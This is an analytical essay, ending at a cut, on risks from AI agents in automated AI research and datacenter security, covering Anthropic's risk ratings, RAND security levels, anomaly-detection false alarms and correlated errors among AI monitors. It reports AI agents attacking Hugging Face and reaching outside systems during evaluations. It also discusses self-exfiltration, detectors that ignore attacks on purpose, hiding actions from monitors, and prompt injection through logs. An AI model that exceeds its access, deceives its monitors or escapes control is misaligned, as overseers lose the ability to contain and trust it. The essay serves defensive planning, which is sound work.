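In February, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". In August, it rated the risk from roughly the same threat, now called misalignment in high-stakes settings, as "low". The August rating also covered Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic doesn't plan to release and considers somewhat more capable than any model it has released.

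The August report breaks the risk into three kinds of misalignment. Known misalignment is the kind that the company has reason to think exists. Unknown pervasive misalignment would affect a model's behaviour across a broad range of situations, and unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only in particular ones. For each kind, Anthropic multiplies three quantities:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

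It then adds up the results. thezvi accepts this as bookkeeping but points out that nobody can measure most of the quantities. The product is also sensitive to errors with a common cause. If a model were better at hiding than Anthropic thinks, both the probability and the unprevented share would be higher than estimated.

Anthropic also distinguishes between reversible and irreversible threats. The company can undo the damage from a reversible threat if it finds the problem in time, for instance by removing a hidden flaw from its code or retraining a model on clean data. The argument about repeated attempts applies to reversible threats, because catching one attempt can lead staff to the rest. Anthropic treats diffuse sandbagging separately, since there may be no distinct attempt to catch. It argues that such sandbagging is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself and that the company could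 still notice it.

Discovering an irreversible threat late may not help. Anthropic thinks the most likely such threats are a model copying itself to outside computers and a persistent rogue internal deployment, and it expects to stop either before it does catastrophic harm. thezvi isn't convinced that the company could reliably stop a future model from copying itself out, or limit the damage afterwards.

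The distinction between reversible and irreversible threats is useful, but a reversible threat can become irreversible once other systems depend on the faulty model. A company that automates research therefore needs to know how quickly it can find a fault and how much new work will depend on the faulty model by then.

According to thezvi, Anthropic's individual claims would have supported a "very low" rating for the risks that its pathways cover, but it chose "low" because it had become less certain. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. These explanations are compatible, because the incidents gave Anthropic reason to trust its own evidence less, even though it didn't announce that it had found a scheming model. thezvi agrees with the new rating but not with the claim that the list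 of eight pathways is sufficient. Preparing for those eight doesn't show how Anthropic would cope with a threat that isn't on the list.

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reasoning several times. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers an earlier report about Claude Opus 4.6, found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* was more critical. METR didn't think Anthropic had adequately supported the February report's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

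METR's review of the August report came out on 20 October. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summarizes it as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low. METR's agreement that the risk is low is reassuring about Anthropic's current models. Its doubts about the method matter more for future models, because Anthropic would use similar reasoning to decide whether those are still low-risk.

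### Faster progress as a separate concern

Research automation may also need limits even when it works as intended. If it makes AI progress much faster, people have less time to test new models, understand them and adapt laws and institutions. In February, Anthropic warned that rapid automated research could disrupt the balance of power within and between nations even if it stayed under human control.

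Suppose a thorough safety evaluation takes three months. If automation doubles the pace of AI research, a company's models will improve as much in that time as they used to in six months, so the results will be further out of date when they arrive. The company could run the evaluation faster, but some of the work depends on people thinking through the results or watching a model in real use, which AI may not speed up much.

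Anthropic said in August that AI made its internal research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR's November estimate of the pace of progress was close to a doubling, and thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI systems building better AI systems, which then do the same.) Anthropic warned in its filing that AI could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", as quoted in KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026).

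Faithful agents also speed up safety research, which could partly make up for the faster pace of other AI research. To make up for it fully, safety research would have to speed up as much as the rest, and so would the people and institutions that have to act on it. A government that needs two years to pass a law still needs two years when an AI company's experiments run faster.

Strictly speaking, this concern doesn't make research automation safety-critical, because nothing has failed. It also needs different remedies, because better monitoring can reduce the risk of sabotage but doesn't slow down agents that behave well. If speed is the problem, a company has to limit how much research it automates or how quickly it trains stronger models. It would have to count even harmless tasks, because the concern is their combined effect.

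### What a ban would cost

A complete ban on AI in AI research would address both concerns but would also stop AI from helping with safety. In August 2026, Anthropic's automated researchers mitigated all ten alignment failures the company gave them. Human safety researchers are scarce, so agents that can do this work could be very valuable, especially if capabilities keep improving quickly.

The result doesn't show that agents can take over safety research. The agents worked on ten failures that someone had already identified for them, but the hardest problems may be ones nobody has noticed. A fix can also make a model do well on the test for a failure without removing the cause. Anthropic's first two pathways would damage safety research itself, so people need to check the agents' results with tests that the agents didn't write and can't change.

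A ban would also remove some existing protection. Companies use AI to help monitor other AI systems, and human staff couldn't read everything the agents produce. If a company banned AI monitors but kept some agents for other work, it could become less safe.

Limiting AI research automation also has a commercial cost. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to "close the loop", so that AI improves AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. A company has an interest in saying this, and losing market share isn't a safety argument by itself, but the competitive pressure makes one company unlikely to stop on its own. Limiting only the most dangerous tasks is easier to defend and would keep most of the benefit.

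### Four tasks compared

The case for a narrower limit depends on having a way to tell these tasks apart, and the three tests of severity, independent safeguards and recovery in time provide one.

Literature search is the easiest case. It isn't safety-critical, even if nobody supervises it. An agent may miss a relevant paper or describe one wrongly, so a research team could lose weeks. But researchers can open the papers themselves, and an idea taken from a bad summary will usually fail when they try it. The search would come closer to being safety-critical if a company decided that a training method was safe because an agent found no evidence against it, and nobody looked any further.

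Speeding up code is a little harder to classify. An agent that rewrites a training program to run faster could introduce a subtle error, which might affect every model the company trains with it. Engineers can check for errors by running the old and new versions on the same inputs and comparing the results, and they can restore the old version if something is wrong. The task usually isn't safety-critical if they make this comparison. If they don't, or if the agent can also change the logging and monitoring code, an error could go unnoticed until it has affected several models. Faster code also directly speeds up AI progress, so a company could reasonably limit this work even if every change is correct.

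An AI agent that writes a bad safety test can cause harm indirectly, by making a dangerous model look safe. The severity depends on what the company will let the model do after it passes. Writing the test is safety-critical if the company relies on that test alone, but the test matters less if people and other tools examine the model separately. Using one model to write both the training code and the tests is especially risky because both can have the same blind spots. One good way to check a test is to run it on models deliberately built with known faults and see whether it finds them.

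Unattended training runs range from harmless to safety-critical. An agent that trains a tiny model in a sealed environment, with a fixed limit on computing power, can't do much damage, and people can delete the result. If a run could produce a model more capable than any the company has, the company can still delete the finished model, but harm can start during training, because in much of modern training the model acts in practice environments instead of only reading text. IBTimes UK reported that Anthropic suspended some of its higher-risk training environments after its models gained access to outside systems during evaluations. A large unattended run is therefore safety-critical unless something outside the agent's control can stop it in time, and nobody should use the resulting model until people have tested it independently.

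## Whether datacenter security is safety-critical

An AI company's research agents run on the same computers that hold its most valuable models. If someone copies a model's weights, the company's tests, monitoring and usage rules no longer apply to the copy. Datacenter security therefore guards against severe harm. But AI can do very different jobs within it, from flagging an odd login to rewriting access rules, and errors are much more serious in some of these jobs than in others.

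### What the company protects, and against whom

The weights matter most because they contain the result of everything the company spent on training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4. Using the finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Prices have changed since, but a thief still avoids the cost of training. Thiergart, who co-leads a task force that wants US AI companies to be able to reach the highest level of security, points out in *Security* (2025) that a thief can also remove the safety training.

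Training code and research ideas are harder to guard than model weights. Weights are a few very large files, while RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* describes ideas as spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. Someone can pass on an important idea in a short conversation. A tool that flags huge file transfers may detect a theft of weights, but not the theft of a few lines of code.

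The company also has to protect its credentials (the passwords and digital keys that give access to everything else), its computing power, which an intruder or a rogue model could use, and its buildings. RAND's study of model weight security lists 38 methods of attack, including password guessing, bribery and armed break-ins. A company that is good at stopping one kind of attack can still be vulnerable to another.

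Attackers may be outsiders, such as criminals and foreign intelligence agencies, or the company's own staff. Thiergart mentioned an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design. She argued that companies should also treat their AI models as a new kind of insider threat. Like employees, models have legitimate access to the company's systems, so defenses designed to keep outsiders out do little against them.

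### RAND's security levels

RAND defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. It drew on interviews with more than 30 experts and listed minimum measures for each level. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Monitoring it adds | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Records of who accessed what | None specified |
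| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Records of all sensitive actions, and tracking of copies of the weights | None specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Automated anomaly detection and continuous checks by people | 2 |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Logs protected by hardware, with anomaly detection across them | 4 |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Nothing further; the weights mostly stay on a fully isolated network | 8 |

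RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. The experts largely agreed on the first two levels but disagreed deeply about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a determined major state. The levels cover only the theft of weights, so a company could reach SL4 and still be open to sabotage of its training data, which was one of the main concerns about research automation.

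In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier companies were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, though some were well behind. A year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), an essay on the security of internal models, put frontier companies broadly at SL3. It credited Anthropic with some measures close to SL4, such as letting only approved programs run and limiting how much data can leave its network. Both assessments are informed opinions that don't rest on a published audit.

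The essay also lists several lapses at Anthropic in spring 2026. A misconfigured publishing system revealed information about Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, and the company accidentally exposed the source code of its coding agent. In April, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview. These were failures of configuration and supplier control, both of which RAND covers at SL2, and advanced measures don't help much when such basics fail.

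SL3 would still leave the weights exposed to capable states. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends SL3 as appropriate for the models of its time, mainly because criminals might steal the weights and publish them. The post says that real assurance would take SL5, but that a careful company shouldn't adopt it alone, partly because less careful rivals would rush ahead. That argument is reasonable from one company's point of view, but following it would leave the weights exposed for as long as rivals don't adopt SL5 either.

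### How anomaly detection works

Automated anomaly detection, which RAND introduces at SL3, is also the use of AI that the essayist defended in 2025. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) distinguishes it from signature detection, in which engineers decide in advance what an attack looks like and software searches for matches. Signature detection is quick and reliable for known attacks but is poor at detecting new ones.

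An anomaly detector instead learns what is normal for each user or machine and flags deviations. If an account that usually opens a few documents a day starts copying hundreds of gigabytes at night, the detector raises an alert even if nobody has seen that attack before. It can also catch employees who misuse their legitimate access. But a patient attacker can change their behaviour gradually until the detector classifies it as normal. AI agents probably make anomalies harder to detect too, because an agent may have good reasons to read thousands of files at night and do something entirely different the next day.

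The bigger difficulty is that attacks are rare. Suppose a datacenter records a million events a day, such as logins, commands and file transfers, and 10 of them are hostile. The detector flags 99% of the hostile events and only 0.1% of the harmless ones, which sounds excellent. (These numbers adapt Axelsson's example.) It will raise about 10 true alerts a day and about 1,000 false ones. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a given alert is real is

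(0.00001 × 0.99) / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0098

or about 1%. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, a day's alerts take about 170 hours. The company would need 21 people working eight-hour shifts on nothing else.

A detector that caught every hostile event would add only one true alert every ten days, so the false-alarm rate matters far more. It would have to fall a hundredfold, to one in 100,000, for half of the alerts to be real. Axelsson reached a similar figure with slightly different assumptions. Even at that rate, he doubted that people would keep paying attention. Studies of power stations and factories suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm if half of its warnings are false, although nobody had run such experiments in computer security.

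The example is simplified. Real tools group related events, so staff may see one alert for a whole attack, and missing one step doesn't matter if the detector catches the next. On the other hand, many datacenters have fewer than ten hostile events on a typical day, and on a day without an attack every alert is false. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that researchers should study false alarms as closely as correct ones. That would help engineers remove common causes of false alarms, but attacks would still be rare.

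A company with 1,000 false alerts a day will want a language model to read them. The model can look up the account's history, compare the event with earlier ones and judge the alert in seconds. At first it may only recommend which alerts to close. Once it has been right for a few months, someone will suggest letting it close the obviously false ones itself, after which no person will see them.

### Missed attacks, wrong blocks and misused access

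The most familiar failure is a missed attack, which can happen even when the detector is right. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June to suspicious activity by its agents. The staff on call looked into it and decided the evaluation didn't have to stop, and the agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

OpenAI's response was better in September but still slow. When a research model gained limited internet access on 20 September, monitoring flagged it in under 15 minutes and a person soon began to review it. The run failed to stop automatically, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026). The detector worked in both cases, so a better one would have made little difference without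 a better response.

A security tool can also do harm by stopping legitimate work. The best-known large-scale example is the failure of CrowdStrike's Falcon software on 19 July 2024. Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that this lets it monitor activity across the whole machine, block malicious programs as they run, and start before most other software. Running in the kernel also means that a serious error in Falcon can crash the whole machine.

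CrowdStrike sent out new detection rules of a type that expected 21 pieces of information, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. Earlier rules of this type accepted any value for the 21st, so the software never looked it up. One of the new rules required a particular value, so the software tried to read an item that wasn't there, and Windows crashed.

Several rounds of testing had missed the mismatch because these seemingly separate safeguards had the same gap. The test rules accepted any value for the last item, and the program that checked new rules assumed that all 21 items would be present.

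The faulty update was live for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reported Microsoft's estimate that the update affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, fewer than 1% of the total. It still took television stations off air, disrupted flights and led hospitals to cancel appointments, according to The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown*. Delta Air Lines claimed that the outage cost it $500 million, according to This Week Health's *CrowdStrike Reveals Root Cause of Global System Outages*. That is 50 times the loss the US Department of Defense classes as catastrophic. It took until 29 July for about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors to be back online.

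The Falcon crash shows how much damage a trusted tool can do when it acts on millions of machines before anyone can check the first few. It doesn't show how often AI makes bad security decisions, because Falcon crashed rather than mistaking a customer for an attacker, and CrowdStrike says the faulty rules were separate from its AI detection. CrowdStrike now releases new rules in stages, starting with a small group of machines, and gives customers more control over when they receive updates. An AI company could limit a security agent in the same way.

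The third failure is misuse of the tool's own access. A detector has to read a great deal to spot odd behaviour, and from that it can learn where the weights are, which accounts can reach them and what the company watches for. An intruder who takes over the detector gets this information, as does a misaligned model used as the detector. Axelsson expected in 2000 that attackers would increasingly target detection systems as companies installed more of them. If the detector is a language model, an attacker can also plant text in a log that the model may treat as an instruction.

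The essayist's case for anomaly detection has a gap. If the detector only adds to existing protection and nobody relies on it, a missed attack leaves the company no worse off than before. If it can't act, it can't block anything. But an extra detector needs the same access as one the company relies on, so the risk of misuse remains.

The company can greatly reduce that risk by giving the detector read-only access. It can send the detector copies of the logs with passwords and keys removed, and accept only an event number and a score in return. The detector then can't change the machines it monitors and has few ways to pass on information. The company should keep the original logs, and a record of what the detector read and flagged, where neither the detector nor the agents it monitors can alter them. RAND puts hardware protection for monitoring logs at SL4, so many companies may not have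 it yet.

Neither measure prevents a detector from deliberately ignoring an attack. But if the logs are intact, investigators can later find out what the detector saw and failed to report. And if the other protection is still in place, the attack won't succeed just because the detector ignored it.

### Six jobs, from flagging anomalies to changing the rules

Most security jobs rate similarly on two of the three tests for a safety-critical use, severity and recovery in time, because the theft of a model that could help people cause mass harm is severe and irreversible. The jobs therefore differ mainly in their independent safeguards.

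A read-only detector that flags anomalies becomes safety-critical only if staff stop looking for intruders in other ways.

Sorting alerts can also amount to deciding which attacks anyone investigates. Suppose the staff from the earlier example can check 100 of about 1,010 alerts a day. A model that ranks the alerts in effect dismisses the other 910. If staff also check 50 of those at random, a real alert among them has only about a 5% chance of being found. Over several months, random checks would show how often the model is wrong, but they would rarely catch a particular attack in time. Sorting is therefore safety-critical when nobody reads the bottom of the list and no other system would catch the attack. A simple rule that always sends alerts about the weights to a person would help, as would combining detectors with people in the ways the next section describes.

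Using a model to look for flaws in the company's software isn't safety-critical if the model works on an isolated copy of the systems and the company doesn't treat a clean result as proof of safety. A missed flaw then leaves the company no less secure than before, and a false report wastes an engineer's time. Engineers can usually check a reported flaw by reproducing it. The company has to protect the list of unfixed flaws almost as carefully as the weights, because the list would be very useful to an intruder. Letting the model write the fixes also gives it more authority, and a bad fix can introduce a new flaw.

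Isolating machines means cutting them off from the network when they seem to be under attack. The argument for letting AI do this alone is that it can respond faster than a person. At 10 gigabits per second, a thief can copy one terabyte in about 13 minutes, and the weights of a frontier model can take up several terabytes, so a person who responds in two hours would be too late. But an agent that can isolate any machine could also halt a training run or, worse, cut off the systems that monitor other agents.

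The company can reduce both dangers. It could let the agent isolate only a few machines an hour, prevent it from isolating the monitoring systems, and give staff a way to reverse its decisions that doesn't depend on the agent. It could also limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which would give people more time to respond. At 10 megabits per second, the same terabyte would take more than nine days. RAND includes hardware-enforced limits of this kind at SL4. Some of its experts considered them very effective and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would do little good and a lot of harm to legitimate use.

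With those limits in place, wrongly isolating a machine is usually an expensive nuisance, but failing to isolate one is safety-critical if the company relies on the agent to stop a theft and nothing slows the thief down.

Granting access is more dangerous than refusing or removing it because a mistake is hard to see. Once an intruder has valid permission, much of what they do looks authorised, and revoking it later doesn't recover what they copied. RAND's experts couldn't agree on how many people should have access to the weights, and some wanted no more than a few dozen. An agent that can give people or other agents that access without anyone else's approval is safety-critical. At SL3, RAND's measures for sensitive actions include approval by more than one party, and an agent could prepare the request for them. An agent that can only refuse or remove access is less risky because its errors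 mostly inconvenience people, though it shouldn't be able to lock out the security team.

A model has the most authority when it can change the rules that determine what the detectors look for, which machines are exempt, who can approve access and what the model itself may do. One bad change can disable several safeguards at once, including those that would have revealed the change. Changing the rules is therefore safety-critical in almost every case, even though recital 55 of the EU's AI Act would exclude a component used solely for cybersecurity. A model can still suggest changes, but people should approve them. The company should also test them on a few machines first and keep a way, out of the model's reach, to restore the old rules.

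### Models that test the systems meant to hold them

AI can already be very good at finding security flaws. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reduced its models' connections to the internet during training and testing but kept a few services for logging, authentication and similar purposes. It then had teams of agents attack its own training environments. Business Standard reported in October 2026 that the agents found weaknesses in "almost every one" of the services that gave them limited internet access. OpenAI patched the software, tightened its network limits and told the suppliers.

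The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that some of the flaws were previously unknown. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, claimed that the company's cyber models had secured it "far beyond what we could have unassisted", quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). OpenAI sells such models, so it has an interest in saying this. But the general finding reflects badly on OpenAI's earlier security, which makes it more believable.

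Attackers have these tools too. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the time between discovering a flaw and confirming a way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. A company that relied only on people to find its security flaws would probably find many of them too late. AI can also help defenders during an attack. OpenAI credits Hugging Face's security team and its AI agents with detecting and stopping the July intrusion.

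In December 2025, OpenAI's security research agent, Aardvark, was still in private beta, according to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*. By August 2026, OpenAI expected models "to soon drive most security work, including defending against other models". It considers this crucial because its safeguards would then improve along with the models they guard against.

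One objection is that the company would be asking models to help secure the systems meant to contain them. *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, a post on LessWrong, warns that a model that helps write the security code confining it to the company's computers could exploit that role to escape. The post calls for companies to log all internal use of their frontier models, analyse the logs for signs of scheming and follow up on anything worrying. As models improve, it recommends adding controls that can intervene while a model is working. One commenter pointed out that AI systems already remove essential features when they try to improve code, so they could remove a security check without any bad intent.

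The objection applies most strongly to models that write security code, grant access or change the rules. It is weaker against models that look for flaws, because a person can confirm a flaw that a model reports, although nobody can confirm in the same way that the model has reported everything it found. OpenAI's result shows that the weaknesses existed, but not that the agents found all of them or would have reported one that a later model could use to get out.

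This matters more now that OpenAI uses the tests to decide whether frontier training can go ahead. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, the company said that it has made large-scale testing by agents part of its safety cases for those decisions. If the agents find nothing serious, that counts in favour of starting the run, so OpenAI is relying on them to be thorough and honest. Their work is then safety-critical unless other evidence would reveal what they missed. OpenAI could plant known flaws in the test environment and measure how many the agents find, although a model that recognised the planted flaws could report those and keep quiet about others. It could also use models from another developer, which are less likely to share the same blind spots or aims.

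Outside testers are another independent check. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrusted AI, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times reported that one of them could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings in October.

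## Using AI as an added layer or as a replacement

In 2025, the essayist accepted AI anomaly detection in a datacenter as long as the company didn't depend on it to catch everything. This is partial reliance, where the AI's output helps but safety doesn't depend on it being right. Under full reliance, nothing else would prevent the harm if the AI failed.

### A test for partial reliance

A company can find out how much it relies on an AI system by asking whether its other safeguards would still work tomorrow if the AI stopped responding, made errors or acted against the company.

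An AI that detects attacks can stop working, perhaps because of an outage or because the company has to switch it off. It can also keep working but mark a real attack as harmless. A hostile AI can use its access against the company, for example by hiding an attack or changing the logs. Staff who do their own checks can cope with an AI that stops working or makes mistakes, but not with a hostile one that can delete the records they check.

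Security managers have to ask whether human guards could be hostile, and the same question is reasonable for a protective tool. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites.

The company also has to decide what "still hold" means. A sensible standard is the level of protection it would accept if it had no AI.

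### What a second layer adds

Suppose a company's security staff miss 5% of attacks and an AI detector misses 10%. The staff check what the AI flags and also look for attacks themselves, so an attack gets through only if both the staff and the AI miss it. The chance of that is the 5% that the staff miss, multiplied by the share of those attacks that the AI also misses.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Attacks missed |
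|---|---|---|
| People alone | | 5% |
| Both, with independent errors | 0.05 × 0.10 | 0.5% |
| Both, but the AI misses half of what people miss | 0.05 × 0.50 | 2.5% |
| Both, but people relax and miss 30% | 0.30 × 0.10 | 3% |
| Both, but people relax and miss 50% | 0.50 × 0.10 | 5% |
| AI alone | | 10% |

Adding an AI that is worse than the staff can still cut missed attacks by a factor of ten, but replacing the staff with it would double the number missed. These numbers are only illustrative.

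If the AI's errors are independent of people's, staff who relax because of the added layer would have to miss ten times as many attacks as before to cancel out its benefit. But if the AI misses half of the attacks that people miss, the benefit is gone once people miss 10%. If people miss 30%, the combined system misses 15%, three times the 5% that staff missed without AI.

If the AI stopped raising alerts, the company would again miss 5% of attacks if its staff had stayed as careful as before, but 30% if they had relaxed. While the AI is working, it and the relaxed staff together might miss only 3%, which looks like an improvement on the original 5%. The company could therefore fail the test without any sign of trouble in its overall results.

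A company can also come to rely on the AI even if its staff stay just as careful. If it considers a 5% miss rate too high to store its most valuable model safely, but stores it because the AI lowers the rate to 0.5%, it depends on the AI being right.

### Why separate safeguards fail together

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause defeats several safeguards at once. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) gives the example of a DC-10 airliner whose backup hydraulic lines all ran through the same part of the fuselage. When an accident destroyed that part, the plane lost all its hydraulics.

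Safeguards can share a weakness even if they have no parts in common. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. This works very well if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing them with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers then ran all the programs on a million random cases.

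Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together in about 126 cases (a figure implied by the researchers' test statistic). Two or more actually failed together in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. Knight and Leveson attributed such mistakes to people separately finding the same parts of the problem difficult, not to the specification.

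Students wrote all the programs, which were short. The researchers warned that the result might not apply to other problems. Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the work, which led to *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports a similar result for AI coding agents. Given the same specification, agents using models from several developers produced 48 working programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many agents had made the same mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them.

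Majority voting still helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single programs' failures, and two better ones could easily outvote it. Voting can't remove a mistake that most of the programs in a group share. The worst group still failed 419 times, because at least two of its three programs were wrong in the same cases.

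### How often different models make the same mistake

One reader of Marcus's post suggested that AI systems could check one another, as people do in organisations. How well that works depends on how similar the systems' errors are.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than the best single model's 90.5%.

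At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. This matters for attack detection because a company can investigate whenever any detector raises an alert, not only when most of them do. It would then miss only the attacks that every detector misses, but it would also have to handle every detector's false alarms, which the previous section showed can overwhelm the staff.

Even with that rule, several AI detectors aren't a good replacement for people. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured the correlation between models' errors when they judge the quality of other models' answers, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same errors. The correlation averaged 0.42 between frontier models from different providers, about the same as between Google's Gemini models (0.40).

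Suppose the company replaces its staff with two AI detectors that each miss 10% of attacks. With independent errors, they would both miss 1%. With a correlation of 0.42, they would both miss

0.10 × 0.10 + 0.42 × 0.10 × 0.90 ≈ 0.048

or 4.8%, which is hardly better than the 5% that the staff missed alone. Judging answers isn't the same as detecting attacks, so the real correlation could be higher or lower.

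Adding more models of the same kind soon stops helping. By a standard formula, *n* judges with an average error correlation of *ρ* are worth about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. When *ρ* is 0.42, six judges are worth 1.9, and an unlimited number would be worth only 2.4. This fits the measurements fairly well. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judges from seven model families were worth about two independent ones.

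A more varied group of models does better. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that adding five open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) to six frontier models raised the number of independent judges the group was equivalent to from 1.9 to 3.8 on one set of answers and from 2.0 to 3.1 on another.

It isn't clear whether models will share more errors as they improve. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. But Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found that stronger models' programs failed in more distinctive ways. The programs still failed together far more often than by chance, especially on unusual inputs. Voting among five programs gave only 44% of the benefit it would have given if their failures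 were independent, and less than 30% if one model had written all five. A company that uses the same model to write and review code should therefore expect the review to catch far fewer errors than the model's accuracy suggests.

People may be a better second layer, because their errors seem more varied. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three companies' models and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors. For human forecasters, the correlation is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. The models included GPT-4o, which is now old, and the comparison doesn't show how often people and models miss the same attack. A company would have to measure that for its own staff and detector.

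### Faults that someone chooses

The calculations so far treat attacks as random. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, an article about protecting nuclear sites, Bunn (2004) points out that security has to work against intelligent people, who may think of something the designers didn't. In the example where people and the AI both miss 2.5% of attacks, a skilled attacker will look for exactly those attacks. Once the attacker finds one that works, the average miss rate is no longer a good measure of the risk.

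If every safeguard has the same blind spot, they all miss the same problems, so the company can't find the blind spot by comparing their results. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes this point about groups of models that score another model's answers. It recommends testing whether the scoring models are independent, using answers from a model trained to get high scores from them, instead of inferring independence from the scoring models' names or makers.

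A misaligned detector would be worse still, because it could miss attacks deliberately. It might catch 90% of attacks in every test, then ignore the one attack that serves its aims. Staff would then be the only protection, and even careful staff might miss the attack if the model had learned what they usually overlook. For deliberate faults, the systems the AI can access and change matter more than its average miss rate.

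Mock attacks by an independent team can partly measure how often people and the AI miss the same attacks. In 600 mock attacks, the company should expect both to miss the same 3 attacks if their errors are independent, but 15 if the AI misses half of what people miss. The team should design some of the attacks to get past both. But a model that recognises the exercise may behave better than it otherwise would.

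### How an extra layer becomes the only one

Adding safeguards can also change how people behave. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that hiring more guards could make nuclear sites less secure. Norman summarises the three reasons: the guards may share a weakness, each may work less carefully because others are also checking, and people at the site may take more risks because they feel safer. More than 100 people took part in reviews of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, but it still crashed in 2004, apparently because its switches were upside down.

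How much this matters depends on how much each added guard weakens the others. In one of Sagan's illustrative models, guards start at 75% effectiveness and each extra guard lowers everyone's by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. Bunn showed that if each extra guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by 5% of its current value, protection quickly rises to nearly 100% as the force grows. He added that a larger force makes it possible to require two people for critical jobs. Ghaffarzadegan (2008) later simulated a security system in *How a System Backfires* and found support for two of Sagan's three reasons, but a simulation can't show how strong the effects are at a real site.

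An AI company could easily move from partial to full reliance on AI without anyone deciding to. The number of alerts grows with the number of agents, so staff start to look only at the alerts the AI ranks highest. When someone leaves, the manager doesn't replace them because the team seems to be coping. The remaining staff investigate fewer attacks themselves and gradually lose the skill, while new staff never learn to work without the AI.

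A good record makes all of this look reasonable. Suppose the company faces 20 serious attacks a year. At a combined miss rate of 0.5%, it would miss about one every ten years. If the rate rose to 3% after the staff relaxed, it would miss about one every 20 months. In either case, most years would pass without a missed attack, and the company might not notice one if it happened.

A company would have to look for earlier signs that it is relying on the AI:

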